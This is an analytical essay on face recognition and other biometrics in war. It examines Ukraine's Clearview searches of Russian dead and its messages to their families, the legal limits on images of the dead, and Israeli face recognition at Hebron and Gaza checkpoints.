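Wilkinson and colleagues argue that when identifying the dead, excluding the right person is worse than keeping a wrong one, since DNA or fingerprint tests can rule out wrong candidates later. That holds only if someone does those tests. Without them, three wrong names in 29 would be a very poor result.

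Of the 841 possible pairs of bodies and people, 812 were wrong, and the researcher accepted nine of them, or about 1 per cent. At the same rate, a list of 1,000 missing people would leave about 11 wrong candidates for each body. Dead soldiers would probably be even harder to identify. The researcher quickly ruled out most candidates by sex, age, skin tone and visible marks, but an army's dead are mostly men, many of them young and similar in appearance.

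The researchers then gave three practitioners 15 pairs, eight of which were of different people. None missed a true match. The practitioner with 30 years' experience excluded seven of the eight mismatched pairs, a newly trained one excluded six, and one with two years' experience excluded only three. With so few pairs, these differences may be largely due to chance.

Death also changes which features are useful for identification. The researchers found that eyes and skin colour helped little even on fresh bodies, and that noses often looked different, perhaps because of pressure from the body bag. Moles, scars, ears and teeth were more useful. Laser scans in two earlier studies showed that the sides of the face bloated and the eye sockets swelled, while the middle of the face and the upper lip shrank.

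The speed of the distortion that sets in around 48 hours after death depends on temperature, weather and insects. In the Milan sample, accuracy did not seem to fall as decomposition advanced, but 76 per cent of the bodies were fresh and none had reached the later stages. The result is therefore little evidence of how accurate identification would be for a soldier who has lain in a field for weeks.

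There is less evidence that facial recognition software can identify the dead. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, has said that the dead are easier to identify by face than by fingerprint, and that the program works despite facial damage. ChannelNews' *Ukraine Begins Using Clearview AI Facial Recognition In Warfare* mentions research for the US Department of Energy that found decomposition affected results, and a 2021 conference paper that called the method promising. An article in the AI Incident Database found little research to support Ton-That's claim, and reported doubts from Luis Fondebrider, a former head of forensic services at the ICRC. Developers normally build these programs for living faces, so the usual accuracy figures can't be relied on for the dead without further testing.

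### Ukraine's searches of the Russian dead

Ukraine is the best-known case of a state using face search on enemy dead at scale. Its defence ministry began using Clearview in March 2022. Mykhailo Fedorov, then vice prime minister, confirmed in Reuters' *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says* (2022) that officials were using it to identify Russian soldiers killed in combat and trace their families.

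Clearview's gallery consists of pictures the company copied from public websites. It held more than 2 billion pictures from VKontakte, a Russian social network, so an ordinary soldier had a fair chance of being in it. The operator uploaded a photograph of the dead man's face and received similar faces with links to the pages they came from. A matching profile could supply a name, a home town and a list of friends.

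According to The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (2022), Clearview had created more than 200 accounts at five Ukrainian agencies within a month, and agency staff had run more than 5,000 searches. In one case, the national police obtained photographs of two dead Russian soldiers on 21 March. Only one had identifying patches on his uniform, so officials ran the other man's face through Clearview's app. It returned pictures of a "similar-looking man", a 33-year-old from Ulyanovsk who posed in a paratrooper's uniform on Odnoklassniki, a Russian social network. Officials tried to contact his relatives but got no reply.

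The match was a good lead, since the man was a paratrooper of a plausible age and the uniform gave some corroboration. But his relatives' silence neither confirmed nor refuted it, and a forensic team would still have wanted a tattoo, a fingerprint or a relative's DNA. Aric Toler of Bellingcat, an investigative group that uses similar tools on living soldiers, told the newspaper that it is easy to make a mistake, but that people are more often right than wrong because they have learned to corroborate their matches.

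The size of the gallery makes corroboration more important. Clearview told Ukraine that it held 20 billion faces. The British street test of Corsight's software implied about one false match in 100 million comparisons, and at that rate a search of 20 billion images would return about 200 false matches. Clearview's program may well do better, and its users can narrow the results by looking for Russian profiles and uniforms. But a gallery this large is likely to contain several strangers who closely resemble any given dead man.

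Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 facial recognition searches on dead and captured soldiers by mid-April 2022, according to Fox LA's *Ukraine using facial recognition to identify dead Russians, contact families* (2022), which relays a Washington Post report. IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022) summarises the same report but says the searches covered the faces of more than 8,600 dead soldiers. Fox LA's wording is more likely to be right, since The New York Times also found officials running searches on prisoners and travellers. An operator may also search for one face several times. The number of bodies must therefore be lower than 8,600, but nobody outside Ukraine's government can say by how much.

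In the same weeks, the IT Army, a group of volunteer hackers who work with the government, said it had identified 582 abandoned bodies and told their relatives. The Week's *Ukraine uses facial recognition to send photos of dead Russian soldiers* describes a video in which the group explained that it also looked for the accounts of friends and relatives pictured with the dead man. The podcast Click Here reported only that the group's program resembled Clearview. Dividing 582 by 8,600 therefore does not give a success rate for Clearview, because the two counts come from different users and possibly different software.

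Fedorov said that families had claimed a high share of the remains, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*. That would be some evidence that the identifications were accurate, because a family that collects a body has a chance to notice a mistake. But NPR's *A Russian body left for weeks outside Kyiv* described many unclaimed Russian bodies. Ukrainian officials blamed the Kremlin for refusing to acknowledge them, and a Russian soldiers' mothers' group said that there was no official list of the dead. Both accounts could be true if Fedorov meant only the families whom officials had reached.

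The error rate is the most important unknown. Neither Ukraine nor Clearview has published how often the suggested names were right, how many bodies investigators checked by other means, or what match threshold they used. The public record is consistent with either a high or a low error rate. The number of searches shows only how much the system was used, and Clearview had an interest in publicising it.

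Ukraine and Russia could together measure how often a face search identifies a body correctly. When Ukraine returns a body with a tentative name, a Russian laboratory can compare its DNA with the family's. If investigators recorded every name the software suggested, including the ones they rejected, a few hundred such comparisons would be enough to estimate the rate.

### Exchanges and the backlog

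The war has since produced the much larger job of naming Ukraine's own dead when Russia returns them. Meduza's *Russia and Ukraine exchange bodies of fallen soldiers* (2026) reports that Russia returned 252 bodies for 23 on 17 September 2026 and 252 for 25 on 22 October. On 26 November Ukraine received 250 bodies and handed over 22, according to Южный федеральный's *Коц* (2026), a Russian report of a war correspondent's figures. In these three exchanges Russia returned 754 bodies and Ukraine 70.

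The dead still have to be identified after they reach Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Recovers Remains of 252 Soldiers in Latest Body Exchange* cites only the Russian side for the claim that the bodies returned in the September exchange are Ukrainian. The army takes them to state medical institutions, where interior ministry experts do forensic examinations and DNA tests. Police regularly find live grenades and other explosives hidden inside the bodies. Some transfers contain the mixed remains of more than one person, which the experts have to separate by examination and DNA testing before they can identify anyone.

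Identification is slow. In Odesa, forensic teams work in converted train cars on bodies that often arrive badly decomposed and without names. They record every clue on each body and compare its DNA with that of families who are looking for someone. *Identifying dead Ukrainian soldiers returned from Russia* (Ritters, 2026) reported in February that the region's experts had identified 700 of 3,000 bodies, or 23 per cent.

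None of these reports on the returned bodies mentions face recognition, and it probably did not play a large part. The faces have often decayed, and mixed remains may not include a face. Face search was attractive for the Russian dead mainly because their relatives were hard to reach, but the laboratory can reach most Ukrainian soldiers' relatives. Click Here reported that Ukrainian investigators used Clearview on their own dead as well as Russians, so face recognition may have helped with some fresh bodies.

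The backlog is consistent with Fonseca's complaint about relying on DNA, but it is hard to tell how much of the backlog other methods could clear without knowing which other records Ukraine holds. Faster fingerprint matching would help only where the skin has survived and the army took the soldier's prints while he was alive.

### Does the duty require a face search?

Hamourtziadou and Wels coined the word necrometrics for the systematic collection of data from the dead about who they were and how, where and when they died. In the Lieber Institute's *Necrometrics and Contextualising Human Remains in Armed Conflict* (2025), they argue from the principle of good faith that states able to use biometrics on the dead should do so. Under that principle, a state must carry out its obligations without defeating their purpose, and they take this to include protecting bodies from decay and damage so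 that the measurements still work.

The point about protecting bodies is the most useful part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on face recognition. A body recovered on the first day is easier to identify by any method, including a relative recognizing a scar. An army with a limited budget would probably name more of the dead by training recovery teams and buying refrigerated trucks than by buying better software.

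It is harder to show that the duty extends to searching a scraped gallery. Article 16 requires an army to record particulars that may assist identification, which it can do by photographing the face and taking fingerprints and a DNA sample. It can then send the record through the information bureau to the country that holds the matching files. On this reading, the army has fulfilled its duty even if it never learns the man's name.

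The ICRC's phrase about using all available means supports Hamourtziadou and Wels better than the text of Article 16 does. If a body has no disc, the enemy government refuses to receive reports, and an officer has a free face search on his phone, it is hard to say that he has done all he can without using it. In its commentary on the Convention, the ICRC also tells states to make sure that their data protection laws do not prevent compliance with Article 16, as Völkerrechtsblog points out.

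A law against galleries of scraped photos would still allow identification by discs, fingerprints, teeth and DNA, so it would seldom prevent compliance with the duty to identify the dead. The face search also intrudes on people outside the war. Clearview compares a dead soldier's face with those of a vast number of people who never agreed to take part, and regulators in several countries have found its collection of photos unlawful. If a disc or a DNA comparison would identify the soldier, the search adds that intrusion and gains only speed.

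The duty, if there is one, is therefore narrow. It would arise only when ordinary methods have failed or the other side will not cooperate, when the face is still in good condition, and when investigators can check the result. Even then, investigators would not need to search the whole web. Families looking for missing soldiers could supply photographs for a much smaller gallery, which would also produce fewer false matches. They would have to be willing to send the pictures to the enemy or to a neutral body such as the ICRC, and Russian families may have good reason to fear sending them to the enemy.

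Speed has some value. A family that hears within a week avoids months of waiting, and the face may no longer be usable for a search by the time an official reply arrives. An investigator could run the search early to preserve a lead and withhold the name until other evidence confirmed it. That would do more to respect the families' right to know than an early but wrong answer would.

Hamourtziadou and Wels also value identification because it helps prosecute war crimes. They cite Ukraine's identification of more than 1,000 members of Russia's 234th Air Assault Regiment, at a time when Russian soldiers face charges. The people identified are suspects rather than war dead, so the example supports a wider use of identification than the duty to the dead can justify.

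### Preparing before anyone dies

The ICRC's Military Personnel Identification Project tries to make such searches unnecessary. Fonseca's team began it in 2023 with a survey of how armed forces identify their dead, which drew 89 completed questionnaires from 52 countries. Representatives of 38 armed forces attended a conference in South Africa in October 2024. By June 2025 more than 40 countries were helping to develop global guidelines, which the team planned to start drafting later that year.

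To prepare for identifying its dead, an army collects comparison records while soldiers are alive and easy to reach. It issues discs and cards, marks uniforms, takes fingerprints and dental records, photographs tattoos and scars, and stores a DNA sample. The laboratory does not have to analyse the sample unless the soldier goes missing, which saves money and means that no genetic profile exists in the meantime. Taking fingerprints requires little more than basic training, an ink pad and paper.

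This is much less intrusive than a search of the public web. The records cover only members of the armed forces, who know why the army wants them, and a fingerprint can identify a dead soldier without involving anyone outside the army's files. The ICRC wants armies to apply purpose limitation and collect only the minimum needed. Rossouw said data protection was still a major concern among armed forces, which disagreed about the rights of their own personnel.

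The main danger is theft of the records. A file of every soldier's fingerprints, face and tattoos would help an enemy recognise prisoners or find people working undercover. Afghans had a similar fear after the Taliban obtained American biometric devices. Storing DNA as unanalysed samples reduces the danger, and storing the other records offline would too. An army could also leave out a searchable face gallery, because fingerprints, teeth and DNA identify the dead more reliably.

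The project also does not help identify civilians, because armies do not enrol them, and it has so far concentrated on state forces rather than armed groups. And it depends on the soldier's own government. If every Russian soldier had left his fingerprints on file before the invasion, Ukraine could have scanned the dead and sent the prints through the Central Tracing Agency, but Moscow would still have had to supply the names.

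## Telling families, and publishing images of the dead

Once investigators have identified a dead soldier, someone has to tell his family. Officially, the news goes through the two governments, but anyone who has found the soldier's social media profile can usually find his mother's too and write to her the same day.

Ukrainians wrote to hundreds of Russian families in this way in the spring of 2022. *Ukraine using ClearviewAI facial recognition to identify Russian war dead* quotes a press account of one exchange. A stranger told a Russian mother that her son was dead and attached a photograph of a man's body in the dirt. She didn't believe it was him, so the stranger sent another picture, of a gloved hand holding the man's military papers. According to Newser's *Ukraine IDs Russian Bodies, Contacts Soldiers' Mothers*, a woman who had received such a photograph wrote back: "Do you want me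 to die? I already don't live."

### Who sent the messages, and why

The Washington Post's *Ukraine is scanning faces of dead Russians, then contacting the mothers* reports that the IT Army, a volunteer group, took direction from the Ukrainian government. The group claimed to have informed 582 families of a relative's death by mid-April 2022. Accounts differ on how many of them received a picture of the body. IAPP mentions images in only some of the messages, but the group's own video, which The Week quotes, presents attaching a photograph as a routine step.

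Government officials sent such messages too. On 13 May Fedorov, who was also minister for digital transformation, told CNN's *Anderson Cooper 360 Degrees* (2022) that his ministry had identified about 300 soldiers, mainly by face recognition, and was writing to their friends and relatives. It is unclear whether his 300 overlap with the volunteers' 582, but the interview makes it hard to blame the practice on volunteers acting alone. Fedorov defended sending the photographs, telling CNN's reporter that the Russians had chosen to come and kill Ukrainians, and she said he expressed no regret.

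Fedorov's account of the purpose had broadened since March, when he told Reuters that the messages were "a courtesy to the mothers". That month he also said the aim was to "dispel the myth of a 'special operation'", according to AFP's *Complex questions as face recognition tech joins Ukraine war*. By May he was telling CNN that the goals were to counter Russian propaganda by showing that Russians were dying in a real war, and to let families collect the bodies. The Washington Post reported that Ukrainians who supported the practice also hoped it would stir up dissent in Russia, discourage other soldiers and shorten the war.

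### How the families reacted

The only figure on the families' reactions comes from Fedorov himself. He told CNN that 80 per cent of the answers were threats to come to Ukraine and kill the senders, or statements that Ukraine deserved what was happening to it. Some of the other people who answered were grateful, and some wanted to fetch the body. He did not say how many families had replied.

That figure is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement to Reuters that families had claimed a high share of the identified bodies. If four in five replies were hostile, few of those families can have been arranging to collect a body when they replied. Some may have changed their minds later, or the early cases may have gone much better than the later ones.

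The percentage also excludes people who never answered. Vasiliy Matenov, a Russian blogger who helped put the two sides in touch, explained the silence in The Moscow Times' *Amid Official Silence, Russian Soldiers' Families Get Answers From the Enemy* (2024), which describes the first months of the war. Some families feared trouble with the Russian authorities if they dealt with Ukrainians, he said, and the military had told others to do nothing. An unsolicited message therefore exposes its recipient to a risk she did not choose.

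Analysts warned The Washington Post that the campaign could backfire. Stephanie Hare, a surveillance researcher in London, called it "classic psychological warfare" and asked whether it was working, or only persuading Russians that Ukrainians were cruel. The hostile replies support her doubt, but they show anger at the senders, not whether anyone changed their view of the war.

Individual cases give conflicting evidence. DW, the German broadcaster, interviewed a Russian mother whose son had died near Kyiv early in the war. She still thought the invasion justified, although she rejected the official term "special operation". Another mother told The Moscow Times that her family's hatred of the Russian government had grown after a Ukrainian woman telephoned her. The caller had found the son's phone book in a town that Russian troops had just left, and promised to give him a proper burial if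 his body turned up. He was alive and had lost the book in the retreat. But this family had opposed the invasion from the start, and the caller had sent no photograph. To measure the effect of such messages, a researcher would have to compare bereaved families who received them with similar families who did not, and few Russians could safely answer such a survey in wartime.

### What the law settles

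The law clearly forbids mutilating or ill-treating bodies, and the ICRC lists both treaty articles and a customary rule to that effect. The law also clearly requires a state to report the enemy dead through the official route. Völkerrechtsblog finds no suggestion in the Conventions, the ICRC's commentaries or the practice of states that a party should contact relatives itself or send them pictures. No article plainly forbids an army to write to a family as well as reporting the death, but an army that writes to the family instead of reporting has not done what Article 16 of the First Convention requires.

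The Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war from "insults and public curiosity". Mahnad (2022) explains in *Shielding prisoners of war from public curiosity* that publishing an identifiable picture can break this rule even without insult or ill will, and even if the prisoner seems willing. Soldiers fight out of duty to their state, and some anonymity protects them from being shamed as individuals and from violence when they go home.

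It is less certain how far this rule covers the dead. *Visual representation of armed conflict-related deaths* (Santini, 2025) quotes the ICRC's 2020 commentary, which applies the ban "in the same fashion" to the bodies of dead prisoners. But many of the Russians in these photographs had probably died in combat and had never been prisoners. Mahnad, an ICRC lawyer, extends the protection to any dead combatant in enemy hands. This reading is sensible because a corpse is as defenceless as a captive. However, states do not have to accept the ICRC's interpretations, and a government could reply that only the general duty to respect the dead applies to soldiers killed in action.

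The ban also has exceptions. A state may reveal a prisoner's identity if there is a compelling public interest, such as when he is wanted for prosecution, or if it is in his own vital interest, such as when he has gone missing. A dead man no longer has such an interest, although his family still wants to know where he is. The rule concerns publicity, so it applies much more clearly to a post on a Telegram channel with a million followers than to a message to one mother.

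### When an image becomes a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes "outrages upon personal dignity" a war crime. A footnote in the court's definition of the crime states that victims can include the dead and need not be aware of the humiliation. Gureghian Hall (2025), in *The war crime of outrages against the personal dignity of the dead*, reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2017 and Sweden's Supreme Court in 2021 both held that customary law already protected the dead in this way. The lawyers Berster and Ambos disagree, and see the rule's placement in a footnote as a sign that states were divided. Gureghian Hall replies that the drafting record shows no such division.

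It is harder to say how serious the act must be to count as a crime. In 2016 a Finnish court convicted an Iraqi sergeant who had posted on Facebook a picture of himself with a severed head, and stressed how many people could see it. In 2019 a Dutch court convicted a man who had posed beside a body fixed to a cross and published the photograph. It acquitted him over another picture, of a foot on a woman's corpse, because he had only forwarded it privately to one person. The judges thought this had continued the humiliation but was not grave enough to be a crime in itself.

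By that reasoning, a private message to a soldier's mother would probably not be a war crime. Her pain makes little difference because the crime, as Santini reads the recent cases, protects the dignity of the dead person, not the feelings of the family. Courts look mainly at how many people could see the image, so a private message may be harder to prosecute than a public post, even when it hurts the family more.

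Lawyers also disagree about intent. Santini finds that courts have generally convicted people who mocked the dead, for example by smiling and making a victory sign, which suggests that courts require an intention to humiliate. Gureghian Hall thinks it is enough that the accused knew the act could humiliate. On his view, wanting to inform the family would not by itself protect a sender from liability. But a plain photograph of an undamaged body, without mockery, is very different from the cases that have led to convictions.

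Human rights law takes more account of relatives. Santini describes a case in which the European Court of Human Rights found that a magazine's picture of a murdered French prefect's body had intensified his family's trauma. Völkerrechtsblog argues that sending relatives pictures of a mutilated corpse for information warfare violates their right to private and family life, though it probably does not amount to inhuman treatment. The argument is persuasive about the harm but does not address jurisdiction. A state owes these rights to people within its jurisdiction, and a mother in Siberia would have trouble showing that she was within Ukraine's.

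### The case for and against contacting families

The defence of contacting families directly starts from Russia's secrecy about its losses. Moscow had announced 498 deaths by 2 March 2022 and last updated its toll on 25 March. Independent media that tracked social media and local news then counted more than 3,000, over twice the 25 March toll, and the analyst Michael Kofman put the losses at about 10,000. When a government hides its dead, families can't rely on official notification, and contacting them directly may be the only way to respect their right to know.

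Some families did learn of a relative's death from Ukrainian images. The Moscow Times describes how relatives of a soldier in the 76th Air Assault Division came across a picture of a dead man in Bucha who looked like him. His brother wrote that they had hoped the picture was fake, until further details confirmed the death. Nobody had sent them the picture, and the Russian army had told them nothing.

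Defenders can add that Ukraine was fighting off an invasion and that the law of war doesn't forbid propaganda as such. An army may drop leaflets urging enemy soldiers to surrender, or broadcast the enemy's losses. If grief in Russia shortened the war, it would save lives on both sides. Critics therefore need a more specific objection than that this was psychological warfare.

These messages are distinctive because the sender uses a mother's grief, and her son's body, to put pressure on a government she may have no influence over. Akin and Dufalla, in *The Moral Ambiguity of Using New Technologies in Identifying the Dead*, compare the strategy with the mobilisation of Russian mothers against the war in Chechnya in 1995, and object that it punishes families for their children's crimes. Hare expects that Ukraine's supporters would call it barbaric if Russian soldiers did the same to Ukrainian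 mothers.

A wrong identification is also worse when the family receives a photograph with it. Sarah Ashbridge, who studies the recovery of dead soldiers at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told The Moscow Times that decomposition could lead to a "significant percentage of wrong identifications", and she expected more in the summer heat. Reports about one soldier from Abakan in Siberia conflicted. Matenov had understood that the man was in detention in Ukraine and found his relatives for a journalist there, but they apparently chose not to reply. A month later, Ukrainian accounts announced his death on his recording studio's page and sent his friends a picture that allegedly showed his body. Under a family photograph, one account commented that he "should've just kept living". Either he had died in captivity or one of the reports was wrong, and The Moscow Times could not establish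 whether he was alive.

### The propaganda-value test

Fedorov attached both of his goals to the same message, so examining its contents is more useful than asking which goal he really meant. A family that wants to bury a son needs his name, some proof, the location of the body and instructions for claiming it. Anything else in the message must have another purpose. A practical test is whether the sender would act the same way if the message had no propaganda value.

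The test applies to how the state tells the family, not to whether it would otherwise have contacted them. Ukraine might have put less effort into finding Russian mothers without the hope of weakening morale, but a useful letter does not become harmful because the sender had mixed motives. Nor does an act fail the test because it makes a good impression. The Christian Science Monitor's *On Ukraine's battlefields, this group respects fallen soldiers* describes Platsdarm, a Ukrainian volunteer group that recovers the dead of both armies so that they can go home. Its leader, Oleksii Yukov, believes that if Russians saw how his team treats their dead, the war "would probably end tomorrow". To pass the test, the group would have to handle the bodies the same way if nobody were watching.

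An act that passes the test can still be unlawful. For example, a state might publish prisoners' names without intending propaganda and yet break the rule that protects prisoners from public curiosity.

#### Private official notice

A private official notice is easy to justify on humanitarian grounds because only the family and the two governments see it, so it has almost no propaganda value. If Russia will not pass on the news, a Ukrainian office could write to the family directly once investigators had confirmed the name by other evidence. The letter could say where the body is and offer proof on request, and Ukraine could send the same details to the Central Tracing Agency. The notice could still endanger the recipient, who may not want a letter from the enemy on her phone.

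#### A searchable public list

Whether a public list passes depends on how it works. Ukraine's interior ministry ran a Telegram channel, Look for Your Own, where relatives could search for captured and dead soldiers. Akin and Dufalla found that it first showed graphic pictures of dead faces, including a few bodies that nobody could have recognised. After criticism, the ministry posted fewer of them by the end of March 2022 and used identity cards or social media photographs instead. By mid-April it was blurring the few dead faces it still showed. The channel evidently did not need the gruesome pictures to serve its purpose. It later posted mainly war news to almost a million people, many of whom had come to look for relatives.

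Lists of photographs are also hard on the people who search them. Worldcrunch reports that Irina Chistyakova, a Russian mother, looked through hundreds of pictures of corpses for her missing son. She did not find him, but she recognised several sons of people she knew. A list searchable by name and date of birth would have spared her most of those pictures.

Publishing the names still exposes the dead to strangers, including neighbours who may hear before the parents do. Ukraine could avoid this by answering individual enquiries, as it did with its hotline for Russian relatives, Come Back Alive from Ukraine. But callers have to contact the enemy, which many Russian families were afraid to do. Families can read a public list without identifying themselves to anyone, so a state could reasonably publish confirmed names even if it had nothing to gain from the publicity, but it should leave out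 pictures of bodies.

#### Unsolicited images

Sending a family an unsolicited photograph of a corpse is not justified on humanitarian grounds. In the exchange with the disbelieving mother, the sender had a picture of the man's military papers but sent it only after showing her the body. Someone who wanted only to inform her would have sent the papers first, or asked whether she wanted to see anything.

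Defenders of sending photographs have a better argument when the body has no identity papers, which is often why investigators searched for the face. A Kremlin spokesman had told Reuters that "too many fakes" were coming out of Ukraine, so a family might reasonably distrust a statement without evidence. But a photograph can also be faked, and at least one mother did not believe the one she was sent. The sender could describe a tattoo, show a belonging, or offer a picture of the face and wait for an answer. If a mother then asks to see her son, sending her the photograph passes the test.

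## Screening people at checkpoints

At a checkpoint, soldiers identify a living person standing in front of them. The result determines within moments whether she goes home, waits or is detained. She can dispute it, but that helps only if someone in the process, from the camera to the stored record, has the knowledge and authority to correct a mistake.

### Hebron's cameras and databases

Researchers know most about the Israeli checkpoints in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank. A 1997 agreement left the city's H2 district, where about 33,000 Palestinians and 800 Israeli settlers live, under full Israeli control. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) counted at least 24 cameras and other sensors on the outside of Checkpoint 56, which many residents have to pass through to reach work, school or a doctor. Settlers use other roads instead.

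The army's software there has three parts. Wolf Pack is a database of West Bank Palestinians that holds their names, addresses, relatives, photographs, permits and number plates, and records whether they are wanted by the authorities. Soldiers used to phone an operator to consult it, and the person they had stopped often waited a long time. Blue Wolf is a phone app that gives soldiers the same records directly, and soldiers in Hebron were using it by 2020. Red Wolf works at the checkpoint turnstiles, and residents described it to Amnesty's researchers in May 2022.

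Amnesty's account of Red Wolf relies heavily on an Israeli commander who served in Hebron and spoke to Breaking the Silence, an organisation of former Israeli soldiers that collects testimony. Two other soldiers independently backed up his description. Residents confirmed part of it, saying that soldiers knew who they were before they showed any papers. Amnesty inferred the link between Red Wolf and the larger database from the similar information that both display. Amnesty wrote to the Israeli government only in April 2023, shortly before publication, and had received no answer by then. When the findings came out, the army said it carries out "necessary security and intelligence operations", according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*. The evidence for face cameras and enrolment is strong, but there is less support for Amnesty's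 suggestion that the system may refuse people without human intervention.

### From the camera to the record

A person entering the checkpoint stops at a turnstile in front of cameras, where Red Wolf photographs her. If the picture is poor, the soldier can take another, so mistakes at this stage are easy to correct. Nobody can correct mistakes this way when a camera is above a moving crowd, because the people in the picture do not know that a search has taken place.

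When Red Wolf does not recognize a face, it adds it to the database without asking for consent. The commander explained that a soldier then matches the face to an identity card until the system can recognize it. On later visits the person is "already lit green" before she shows a document. If the soldier matches her face to the wrong card, the system links her to somebody else's record. An ordinary document check would expose the error on her next visit, because the name on the screen would differ from the name on her card. But two residents told Amnesty that they now pass without showing their papers, which removes the check most likely to reveal the error.

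Such mix-ups are more likely when soldiers rush. According to the soldiers, a battalion held a competition to enter the most new names at the checkpoint. The Blue Wolf app ranked units by the number of faces they had photographed, commanders gave prizes to the leaders, and the highest scores seem to have passed 1,000 a week. If soldiers at that pace put the wrong name on one face in 100, a single unit would add ten false records every week. Soldiers also photographed people away from the checkpoints. In September 2021 B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, filmed them making a family, including the children, line up outside their home for photographs.

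A correct match can still lead to the wrong result if the entry behind it is outdated or mistaken. The Israel Security Agency, which shares control of the West Bank data, collects intelligence on the population and determines who should be arrested. A soldier at the turnstile can seldom tell whether the agency's suspicion is sound, and the person stopped cannot rebut an accusation that nobody has explained to her. A Hebron activist told Amnesty, "There is no influence we can have on the system."

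Red Wolf uses colours to guide soldiers, with green for letting a person pass, yellow for stopping her for questioning and red for arresting her, according to Jordan News. A red result can mean that the software has matched her to the wrong person, or that it has recognised her correctly and an official has listed her, rightly or wrongly. A soldier may notice a mistaken match by comparing her face with the photograph on file, but the comparison cannot show him whether she should have been listed. Proposals to keep a human in the loop usually address only mistaken matches.

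Soldiers can also turn residents away because the database has no record of them. In Amnesty International's *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*, Eyad, a Hebron resident, says that soldiers can tell you your name is not in the database and stop you from reaching your own house. When a checkpoint uses a register of permitted residents, the harm comes from a missed match. The resident can show her identity card, but she still depends on the soldier to believe it over the screen.

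In principle the soldier can overrule the software, but he has an incentive not to, since his commanders will want to know why he let an attacker through, while an innocent person he detains has little means of complaint. What he sees on the screen may also affect how he treats people who are free to go. The Hebron activist said that after a scan "suddenly their behaviour towards us changes", because the soldiers can see all the information.

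The cameras photograph everyone who passes, and the record remains after they leave. A soldier who realises he has stopped the wrong woman can apologise and let her through, but that does not correct the file. Someone with access to the database has to change the entry, and any other system that has copied it needs the same correction. Otherwise, another soldier who doesn't know about the mistake may stop her again.

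### From the hostage search to the roads of Gaza

Israel first used face search in the war to look for its own missing people. After Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, volunteers wrote a program that gathered pictures and video of the attack from social media. They used Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, to compare the faces with photographs from the government and families. Biometric Update's *Israel is using Amazon Rekognition to locate missing and dead* reported two weeks after the attack that the project had identified about 60 missing people and found leads on five more. Hospitals, the police and the army were also using software from the Israeli firm Corsight to identify victims. Refael Franco, a former deputy head of Israel's cyber directorate who first led the volunteers, said they had handed the work to the army because it involved sensitive data that civilians should not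 share.

This is one of the easiest uses of face search to defend. The gallery was small, the families supplied pictures because they wanted a match, and a wrong lead would usually have wasted investigators' time without leading to anyone's detention.

Israeli intelligence officials told The New York Times that the face recognition programme in Gaza also started as a search for hostages. According to their account, relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza*, units including Unit 8200, the army's signals and cyber intelligence corps, later used the programme increasingly to find anyone with ties to Hamas. For this, the army needed a gallery of Palestinian faces rather than pictures of kidnapped Israelis. ITC.ua's *Israel has launched a massive facial recognition program in the Gaza Strip* reports that officers took faces from security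 cameras and from videos that Hamas had posted, and had some Palestinian prisoners help to identify people. The army also set up checkpoints with cameras to enlarge the database.

*Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, by Emelie Andersin for the Lieber Institute, describes the checkpoints that displaced civilians passed through in Gaza. On 23 November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that soldiers were ordering displaced people to show identity papers and undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan". The research group Forensic Architecture identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled cameras. The army had ordered the people of northern Gaza to move south in October, so a family that wanted to avoid the cameras would have had to stay in the battle zone.

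Besides Corsight, Israel used Google Photos, a free app for organising pictures. An Israeli official told The New York Times that it worked better than any alternative and had helped to build a "hit list" of alleged participants in the October attack. For *Google Won't Say Anything About Israel Using Its Photo Software* (2024), The Intercept asked Google how this fitted its rule against using the app to cause serious and immediate harm. A spokesman replied only that the app groups similar faces so that users can label them, and "does not provide identities for unknown people in photographs". This is accurate but does not answer the objection, because an intelligence unit can label a face itself and the app will then find the same person in other pictures.

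The programme made mistakes that led to arrests. Soldiers arrested and beat the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha after face recognition picked him out. They detained him before releasing him without charge, and he told The New York Times that soldiers had called his arrest a "mistake". It is unclear whether the software confused him with another man or correctly matched him to a list that wrongly included him. Marketplace's *Facial recognition part of Israel’s arsenal in Gaza war* (2024), an interview with Sheera Frenkel, who reported the story, refers to a "high error rate". None of these accounts gives the rate, and the number of wrongful arrests is also unknown.

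Corsight had good results in the London street test, but the cameras there were well placed and the watchlist pictures were sharp portraits. The Gaza programme took faces from crowds and grainy drone footage, and some of its reference pictures came from videos of an attack. Corsight said that its software could recognise a person with less than half the face visible. That may be true of some faces, but it does not show how many strangers would also match. The two deployments may also have used different versions and thresholds.

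### The photographs on Amazon's servers

In November 2026 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the upload came from an army department called Rolling Stone, which keeps a large collection of photographs from Gaza and the West Bank. The photographs went to a data centre near Tel Aviv. The department told Amazon it wanted them for a face recognition project using Rekognition, the service that the volunteers had used to look for the missing.

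The 3.5 million figure counts photographs, and nobody has published the number of people in them. Gaza had a little over 2 million inhabitants, so the collection must include several photographs of many people, or West Bank residents, or both. The Rolling Stone database holds millions of identity-card photographs, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, and soldiers were routinely photographing displaced people at checkpoints. Either the database or the checkpoint photographs could account for much of the upload.

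The army declined to discuss the matter with The Jerusalem Post, saying that it does not comment on operational contracts. Amazon's cloud division said that it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its servers and did not discuss customers without their consent. It also denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, describing their visits as routine customer meetings. The claimed lack of visibility is compatible with the leaked documents, because a company can know a customer's plans without seeing them carried out. But if the department did announce a face recognition project, Amazon cannot say that it was unaware of the purpose. The army was already a customer under Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Israel signed with Amazon and Google in 2021.

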